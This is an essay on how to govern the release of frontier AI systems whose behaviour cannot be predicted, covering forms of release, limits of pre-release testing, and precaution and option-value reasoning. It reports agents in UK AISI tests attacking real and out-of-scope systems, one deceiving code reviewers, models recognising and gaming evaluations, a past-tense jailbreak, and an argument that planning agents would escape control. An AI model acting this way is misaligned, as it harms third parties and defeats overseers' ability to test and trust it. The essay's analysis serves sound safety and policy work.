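# Releasing a powerful AI system that neither its developers nor the authorities can fully predict

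## The problem and the argument in outline

Releasing an AI system means putting it to real use. The company that built the system usually decides whether to release it, though sometimes a government decides. Neither can fully predict what the most capable systems will do in untested situations, and other people may bear the consequences. The governance question is who should make these decisions, on what evidence, and with what means of reversing them.

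A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write computer code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. Most of these people use the model as part of an AI system, which combines it with a chat window, filters that block some requests and answers, and connections to the web.

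An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, to carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus, which searches the web, develops software and buys things online for its users. An agent may complete a mistaken purchase or delete a file before anyone notices the error, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a reader acts on it.

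### Why nobody can look up what a trained system will do

A programmer who writes payroll software spells out what the computer should do in each case. The program may well contain errors, but someone can read the code, find the line that computes overtime and work out the pay of an employee who worked fifty hours. Often a tester can also check the code against a specification, a document that states what the program should do.

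Nobody writes such lines for a frontier model. Its developer starts with a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Wherever its output misses the target, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring later outputs closer. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct (as with mathematics and code), which adjusts the weights again.

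The developer chooses the examples, the target and the rewards. Training then produces a very long list of numbers, and no entry in it specifies what the model will do when a user asks about nerve gas, or when an agent comes across a password in somebody's file. Developers write documents about how they want a model to behave, but these describe the aim of the training, and the model's behavior can depart from it. So a developer learns how a model behaves largely by running it, in tests that cannot cover every situation it will meet in use. Bengio and colleagues report a small example, in which researchers got past safety training simply by rewording harmful requests in the past tense, a gap that nobody had written in and nobody would have found by reading the weights.

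### Four forms of release

Release in the broad sense covers every real use of a system, including use by the developer's own staff. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the generative AI systems of 2018 to 2022 on a scale that runs from fully closed, through staged, hosted and programming-interface access, to downloadable and fully open. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. Who can still change or withdraw a system after release matters most to someone deciding whether to release it, and on that basis the scale reduces to four forms.

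| Form of release | Who uses the system | Who can still change it | Who can still withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Restricted access | Users whom the developer picks, such as testers or vetted customers | The developer | The developer, user by user, as long as the weights stay on computers it controls |
| General access to a hosted model | Anyone who signs up or pays | The provider | The provider, or the cloud partner whose computers run the model |
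| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |

A model in internal deployment counts as closed on Solaiman's scale, although its developer may use it heavily. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts such models with what customers receive. The customer version refuses some requests and runs behind content filters, while the internal version may be a "helpful-only" model, designed to comply with any request, and may be able to execute code, launch training runs and alter experimental software. The developer can switch the internal version off at any time, but anyone else would first have to know that it exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the ones the AI research community sees and understands least.

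Restricted access often follows an idea that the researcher Shevlane named "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor what users do and revoke their access. These restrictions can fail. Solaiman notes that users share passwords and screens, and that users who hold the weights can send them to others. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service began.

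The provider of a hosted model can add a filter overnight, roll the model back (replace the current version with an earlier one) or cut off access for everybody. But other companies build products on hosted models, and Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts those companies' operations.

When a model has open weights, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it or recall the old one. The more familiar term, "open source", blurs some differences between releases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that some developers also publish the training data and code, while others publish little beyond the weights and the model's architecture. Ordinary consumers lack the hardware to run large models today, but they can still keep copies.

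A model can pass through several of these forms. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between the steps. Anyone can now download the model. The GPT-2 release was an early example of staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and uses what it learns at each step to decide on the next.

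### Two early statements of the problem

The worry predates powerful AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the then-common assumption that a machine can only give back what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written one of the founding books on control in machines and living things. His counterexample was a checkers program that kept a record of past games and periodically changed how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that such machines were no longer under the fully effective control of their makers.

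He accepted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and criticism after that point can't prevent anything. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after his car has hit the wall.

Wiener then added that people who can change a machine's course may still fail to avert a disaster because they lack the information that would tell them to act. Discussions of off-switches often omit this point. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but falls over because he receives no signals about his body's position. Wiener's commercial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could halt production on any day, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six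 months earlier. Wiener therefore warned that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to intervene, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Twenty years later David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar bind on a much longer time scale. He was concerned with whole technologies, such as the car and nuclear power, and the societies that adopt them, rather than with a machine that outruns its operator, as Wiener was. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his 1980 statement of the dilemma. While a technology is young, society can control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

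The dilemma combines a shortage of information early on with a loss of power later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains both. Information is short at first because a young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only after companies have turned it into products, sold them widely and led people to arrange their lives around them. The power to control the technology declines later because the same widespread use creates firms, workers and customers who have an interest in keeping it as it is and resist changes to it.

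Collingridge recommended choices that society can correct later, rather than concluding that control is hopeless. He favoured keeping several technical options open, and preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it, which mostly concern how to decide when one expects to be wrong.

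Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem for policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to harm.

### The argument as five premises

Applied to the release of a single powerful system, these concerns combine into an argument with five premises:

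1. Some of what the system will do after release, nobody can establish beforehand.
2. Some of that behaviour could do severe harm.
3. The people who could check the system do not see enough of it.
4. The people who decide on release face pressure to release early.
5. Once harm appears, nobody can stop the system in time.

The conclusion is that a release can impose severe and lasting risk on people who had no say in it.

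Most parts of the argument have been made before. Noam Kolt (2024) argued in a law-review article on "algorithmic black swans", his term for extreme harms from AI that are hard to foresee, that new abilities often surprise developers, that leading laboratories are under pressure to outpace one another, and that the organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes. Bengio and colleagues also count unequal access to information, market failure and slow institutions among the obstacles to managing these risks.

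The first two premises concern some behaviour, so a developer who predicts most of what a system will do has not yet answered them. Both premises must also concern the same behaviour. A model that is unpredictable only in its word choice satisfies the premise about prediction but threatens nobody, and a dangerous ability that everyone knows about in advance is a more ordinary problem. "No say" covers people who have no contract with the developer. Users who accept the terms of service have at least agreed to something, but a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake sexual image has not, and developers do not count the harm to her in their accounts.

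The conclusion is also modest. It is only that a release can impose such a risk, not that every release does or that any particular release is wrong. None of the five premises covers what the system is good for or what people lose while they wait for it. Someone could accept all five and still favour release if the benefits were large enough and fairly shared.

### How the premises depend on one another

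A rough calculation shows why the premises have to be assessed together. Suppose that a released system has a probability *p* of a harmful fault that nobody foresaw, and that the fault does damage at a rate *r* until someone stops the system after a time *t*. The expected damage is *p* × *r* × *t*. Better prediction lowers *p*, and a better way to stop the system lowers *t*. Halving either one halves the expected damage, so a developer who is strong in one can tolerate some weakness in the other.

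*Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and argues that, with older technologies, strength in one has often made up for weakness in the other. With ordinary pollution, chemists understood the substances coming out of a factory even when its process was new, and regulation caught up, though usually late. Severe accidents in civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand because they are rare and have complex causes, but control was better. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or standardised designs. The article acknowledges that nuclear safety remains a disputed example, but argues that the record refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma, in which society can never manage a new technology's risks.

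Secrecy and competition affect both *p* and *t*. The time *t* is the sum of the delays in noticing the fault, deciding to act, and carrying out the decision. Secrecy makes the fault take longer to notice, and it also raises *p* when it keeps away an outside tester who would have found the fault before release. Competition raises *p* by shortening the testing, and it delays the decision to act because a company that withdraws its product loses customers to a rival. The conclusion could follow without either of them, since an open and unhurried developer could still release a system with an unforeseen, severe and unstoppable fault. But the premises about secrecy and pressure give a reason to doubt that the developer's own caution, or anyone else's vigilance, will make up for the limited ability to predict and stop faults.

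Being able to stop a system quickly only partly makes up for being unable to predict it. The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and ends when the system is stopped. If an agent erases a hospital's records within a minute, or a user has already copied out instructions for a weapon, a short *t* prevents very little of the harm. Stopping a system usefully also takes some prediction, because somebody has to know what to watch for, as with Wiener's factory owner.

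The weight of each premise also depends on the form of release. A developer is most able to stop a system when it is deployed only internally, but that is also when outsiders see the least of it. If the weights are open, any researcher with the hardware can examine the model, but nobody can recall it.

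## What can and cannot be predicted before release

Premises 1 and 2 depend on what a developer can find out about a system before people rely on it. A hospital, for example, may want to use an agent to book appointments. The developer may not know what the agent can do, such as whether it could break into the pharmacy's computer if it tried, or what it tends to do, such as whether it looks for a password when the booking system rejects a request. Even if the developer has measured both, the agent may behave unexpectedly when the hospital connects it to an old database unlike anything in the tests. Researchers call such a difference between testing and use a distribution shift. Once a thousand hospitals run the same agent, the copies may also compete for the same few specialist appointments and jam the system, which no test of a single copy would reveal.

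A model's ability to do something and its tendency to do it require different tests and remedies. Training can make the agent unlikely to break into the pharmacy's computer without removing its ability to do so. A jailbreak, a way of making a model give help that its safeguards should block, may then bring out that ability. Before release, developers and outside bodies usually test what a model can do or tends to do. These tests, called evaluations, work much better for some kinds of uncertainty than for others.

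### Smooth curves and sudden abilities

Developers can accurately predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as they add data, computing power and weights, so they can estimate a large model's loss from a series of small ones before they pay to train the large one. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) argued that this curve is little help in predicting particular abilities. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. People can also type anything into a general-purpose model, so a developer may not learn of an ability until somebody tries it.

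In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) collected many examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have forecast them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in performance often come from how researchers score the answers.

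A model that improves steadily can appear to improve suddenly if researchers count only perfect answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability *s*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *s*^10. As *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden leap became a steady climb. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

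This result gives developers a better way to forecast by scoring partial success and extending that curve. The method helps less with dangerous abilities, because harm often depends on finishing the whole task. An attack on a company's network that needs fifty consecutive successful steps may achieve little after forty-nine. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes 8% of such attacks, and one that is 99% reliable completes about 60%. A developer who misjudges the reliability of each step by four percentage points will therefore badly misjudge how often the attack succeeds. The method also works only for kinds of attack that the developer has thought to measure.

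Professional evaluators also misjudge what new models will be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and a typical run cost $168. Its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted.

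Part of the surprise came from the test itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended and that there were no human defenders. OpenAI had placed both models at Critical, the top cyber level in its own safety rules, so the developer had detected a large advance. AISI misjudged when this ability would arrive.

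The measured ability of a finished model also depends on choices the evaluators make. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not regard the figures as robust. A regulator who wanted to set a limit in hours would have had to pick one of them. AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes with the cap evaluators put on its computing power, so a score can be too low if the cap is too tight. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a score too high.

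### What a clean test record proves

Testing can prove that a model can do something, but it is much harder to prove that it cannot. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the Brussels think tank CFG, uses lying as an example. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, that is strong evidence that it can lie, but if it answers honestly every time, the tests prove only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

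Developers can use test results to put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *q* per task, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)^10,000, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For any large number *n* of tests without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*.

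If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, an upper limit of three failures in 10,000 tasks allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, and most failures will probably be trivial. But if just one failure in 10,000 did serious damage, 3,000 failures a day would mean about 110 serious accidents a year. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many tasks as customers give the agent in three days.

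This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent. If the developer wrote 200 situations and reworded each 50 times, and the wording makes little difference, it has in effect run 200 tests. The limit is then 1.5%, or 150,000 failures a day.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what customers will ask for. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind that nobody tested, the clean record puts no limit on the failure rate in those tasks, and they could add as many as 100,000 failures a day. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

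In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview a new 24-hour review before letting its staff use it widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was concerned about long tasks on networked computers, and testers can't stress-test many of those in a day. A longer review would have helped, but the institute concludes that testing before release should no longer be the main means of control.

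### When the model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They gave OpenAI's models tasks in which the models could secretly break a rule. Training one of the models, o3, to reason about written rules against such behaviour cut its rate of secret rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%.

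However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the task looked like a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also manipulated this awareness and found that models broke the rules less often when they thought they were being tested. Some of the drop to 0.4% may therefore come from models recognising the test, and the test results alone cannot show how much of the drop would carry over to real use.

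The damage to the evidence depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random 20.6% of 10,000 tests and we threw those out, 7,940 would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 3 to about 3.8 in 10,000. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A test that leaves a password file open next to a difficult task looks contrived, so the tests that check for dangerous behaviour may be the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises all of these, a clean record on them is no evidence that it would behave safely in real use.

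The trend in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is worrying. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He expects that later Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course. The increase does not establish that this will happen, but researchers also can't count any recognition that a model keeps out of its written reasoning.

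Better disguises may help for a while, but they are hard to make. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely, after taking steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic examined four incidents in which an outside partner had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and it found no other case as severe. Testers who rely heavily on simulations therefore risk their model treating a real company's server as part of the simulation.

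### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

AISI had a similar experience in July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents access to the open internet to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and, without being told to, deceived the people who reviewed the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the system and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

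Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included unsanctioned actions. The five models with no unsanctioned actions had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. Nine runs without any are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, so AISI could not have concluded that those models were safer than Mythos 5.

The set-up explains part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. But some agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed, and AISI admitted that it had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. AISI is still unsure when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

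AISI next tested for this behaviour in simulations, where no live system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its filters off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope software after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly which systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

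OpenAI had ranked the two models the other way round, writing in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on a security company's blog. Both sets of results may well be accurate, because a model can keep to its limits in one environment and ignore them in another. A customer who had read only OpenAI's figures could not have predicted AISI's. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

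Information from earlier incidents helped AISI with this kind of testing. AISI said that finding failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and open technical question. This is a fair statement of the first premise, and AISI is best placed to refute it.

Testing agents one at a time also misses how they interact. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, along with materials that later agents found and used. AISI had treated the agents' runs as separate. Agents also worked together in the breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that month. A thousand copies of an agent can form 499,500 different pairs, before counting larger groups or the people who use them, so developers cannot test every combination. They can run trials with many copies at once, which would at least reveal the common problems.

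### How severe the unforeseen harm could be

The second premise requires the unforeseen behaviour itself to be capable of causing severe harm. As far as anyone knows, none of the behaviour in AISI's tests has done so. AISI found that its July incident caused no real-world harm, largely because a human reviewer refused the harmful code. It added that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being watchful rather than on any technical barrier. An intrusion in Australia was serious but far from catastrophic. Help Net Security reports that in September the country's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

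The stronger evidence is the combination of two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model can take over a small, well-defended network without help, and it sometimes attacks systems that its instructions put off limits. An agent with both traits could do severe damage that neither its developer nor its user intended. But AISI measured both without the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. Help Net Security reports that a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

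The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have all recently suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Such misuse indicates the damage that these abilities can do, but it doesn't directly support the second premise, because developers have expected for years that criminals would use AI for hacking. However, developers can't predict well whether the safeguards will hold against a particular attacker or a particular model. The premise is therefore plausible for today's most capable agents, given their abilities and a few near misses.

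### Agents that nobody can test both safely and informatively

For agents more capable than today's, some researchers doubt that testing can work at all. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make this case in the journal *Science*; the other authors are Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent receives a numerical reward and learns to choose the actions that bring in the most of it. The argument has four steps:

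1. An agent that plans to maximise its reward over a long period has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward, and therefore to escape their control if it can.
2. To find out whether a capable agent would do so, testers have to give it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the agent may take it.
3. A fake chance is safe, but it is informative only if the agent believes in it. An agent that sees through the fake has every reason to behave well, since people will release it only if it passes.
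4. So no test of a sufficiently capable agent is both safe and informative.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They go further than requiring an outside body to approve each release beforehand because, they argue, that body would have no valid test to use.

Michael Cohen defended the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He argued that tricking agents into revealing themselves might work for years and produce hundreds of papers, but that all this work would become irrelevant once an agent could recognise the trick. He accepted that a ban would also cover some harmless agents. To limit this, he would exempt systems that purely imitate people and those trained with too little computing power to be dangerous, and he would relax the ban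 once researchers could show that the banned agents were safe.

AISI's two exercises fit the dilemma quite well. When its agents had real internet access, AISI learned how they behave in the real world, but they targeted real people. The simulations put nobody at risk, but AISI said their main limitation was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation. Astra still misbehaved in more than a quarter of runs, which is informative whether or not it thought the setting was real. Evaluation awareness mostly makes it harder to trust tests that find no failures, and for now testers still find plenty.

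The first step of the argument is harder to support with present evidence. Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, but that their strength came from imitating human text. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then, so his point is less reassuring now. Still, AISI's agents seem to have broken the rules to finish a hard task they were given. None of them tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, which an agent bent on protecting its reward might have done.

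The ban would also need a workable boundary. Cohen suggested a rough one based on the computing power used in training. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from agents, and proposes using the length of the action sequences an agent carries out on its own. A model trained with little computing power can become much more capable if its user lets it compute for longer.

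Developers might also get evidence of safety from an agent's design rather than from behavioural tests. Cohen has designed an agent that works in a sealed room and is built to maximise only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence the world outside. He conceded that this would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. If approaches like this mature, regulators could permit some long-term planning agents without relying on clean test results. Until then, the argument gives a good reason not to accept such results as sufficient for the most capable agents, even if one rejects an outright ban.

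### Drugs, employees and ordinary software

Society already accepts many things that nobody can fully predict. The rule of 3/*n* also applies to medicines, so if 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Employers don't know what a new accountant will do when money goes missing, and operating systems contain bugs that no programmer has found. We would have no medicines, employees or computers if we required full prediction, so it is fair to ask why AI should face a stricter test.

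Developers have little track record to judge a frontier model by, because it may have existed for only a few months when they release it. A drug cannot behave better because it is in a trial, but a model might. A job applicant might also behave better when assessed, but employers can draw on references and a lifetime's experience of other people. A previous model's good conduct is a weak guide to its successor's. In AISI's simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs.

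The number of copies matters too. A dishonest accountant harms one firm, but every copy of a model shares the same weights, so a situation that triggers a fault in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. Agents also work fast, day and night. The quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, whereas a drug's side effects build up over months as doctors prescribe it to more patients.

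Liability gives employees and drug companies a reason to be careful. An accountant who steals can lose her job and go to prison, and her employer often has to pay for harm she does at work. Injured patients can sue a drug's manufacturer. Nobody can punish a model in any useful sense, and Kolt doubts that developers will pay for all the harm their systems do to society.

Ordinary software makes it harder to argue that AI should be treated differently, because it also runs at great speed in millions of identical copies, and its licences usually disclaim most liability. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people kept using security software. Engineers could trace that fault to a particular file, which nobody can do with a model's weights, but this mattered little to passengers stuck at airports that day.

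Drugs and employees can't be fully predicted either, so unpredictability alone is not a reason to refuse to release an AI system. The comparison also holds for much everyday AI use. When a clerk asks a familiar chatbot to draft a letter and reads the draft before sending it, there is plenty of experience with similar uses, a person checks the result, and a mistake does little harm. The comparison is much weaker for a new agent that millions of people can start using in the same week, with permission to spend money or change files unsupervised.

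## Whether to release now or wait

The developer of a powerful AI system that nobody can fully predict can release it now, keep testing it, or give it to a few customers first. Each choice carries a risk. If the system is safe, a delay keeps hospitals and businesses from using it in the meantime. If its faults would appear only in real use, the developer and the authorities may learn nothing by waiting.

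Economists usually compare such choices by expected value. They multiply the gain or loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A release with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, so by this measure it is better than doing nothing. The gain includes only what the new system adds. If customers already have last year's model, they lose only the difference between the two models during a delay, which may be small.

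With these gains and losses, release stops being worthwhile once the chance of a bad system passes one in six. Testers may be able to say only that the chance is between 5% and 25%, in which case expected value doesn't determine whether to release.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting when proof of harm is missing. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, according to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, also covers lesser threats and reverses the burden of proof, so a developer would have to show that its system is safe. No number of passed tests can show that a frontier model is safe, so the strong form would amount to a ban.

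The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle also forbids bans. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls it "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, it would forbid both releasing and withholding a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Criminals may use the model to break into hospitals if the developer releases it, but if the developer withholds it, hospitals keep flaws that it would have found, and criminals may find them by other means.

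Sunstein later defended a narrower rule of taking precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives several grounds for it. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophe adds to the expected harm. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't but can still base decisions on the worst case.

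The narrower rule gets rid of much of the paralysis. Under it, a chatbot that drafts letters needs no special precautions, while an agent that can take over a company's network might. But the rule doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe has to be to justify precautions, and it gives little help when either releasing or waiting could lead to catastrophe. A biology model, for example, might help a terrorist design a virus and also help a laboratory design the vaccine. To choose, the developer needs to know what it would gain by waiting.

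### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting can be valuable when an environmental decision can't be undone. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't restore the valley if it later learns that a valuable plant grew there, but if it waits, it can still build the dam next year. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value and later writers often shorten to option value.

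*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest formula for option value, which is the expected result of choosing after learning the truth minus the expected result of the best choice made without knowing it. The difference can't be negative, since anyone who learns the truth is free to ignore it. Fisher stresses that the option has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting and can still act on what they learn.

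Suppose an AI system can be used for two periods. With probability 0.9 it is good and brings a gain of 10 in each period of use. With probability 0.1 it is bad and causes a loss of 50 in each period of use. After one period of use, everyone knows which kind it is. A gain next period counts as much as a gain now, and the system can be recalled without further loss.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
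|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and recall the system if it is bad | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 13 |
| Wait for a test that reveals the truth, then release only a good system | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release now with no way to recall | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If recall works, the developer should release now, because releasing is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9. If recall doesn't work but the test does, it should wait, because waiting is still worth 9 and releasing is worth only 8. If neither works, it should release, because it would learn nothing by waiting and would lose one period's expected gain. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher as accepting that an irreversible act can still be the right one.

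The option value here is 9 − 4 = 5, the expected second-period loss that the test prevents. A developer who forgets that a test is coming will compare 8 for releasing now with 4 for waiting, and release. Arrow and Fisher's correction subtracts the option value from the value of the irreversible choice, which is to release. That leaves 8 − 5 = 3, which is less than 4, so the developer waits.

Neither recall nor the test has to be perfect. A recall that succeeded one time in five would make release worth 9, the same as waiting for the perfect test. A developer without recall should wait only if the test catches more than four in five bad systems, which is a demanding standard when a model may recognise that it is being tested.

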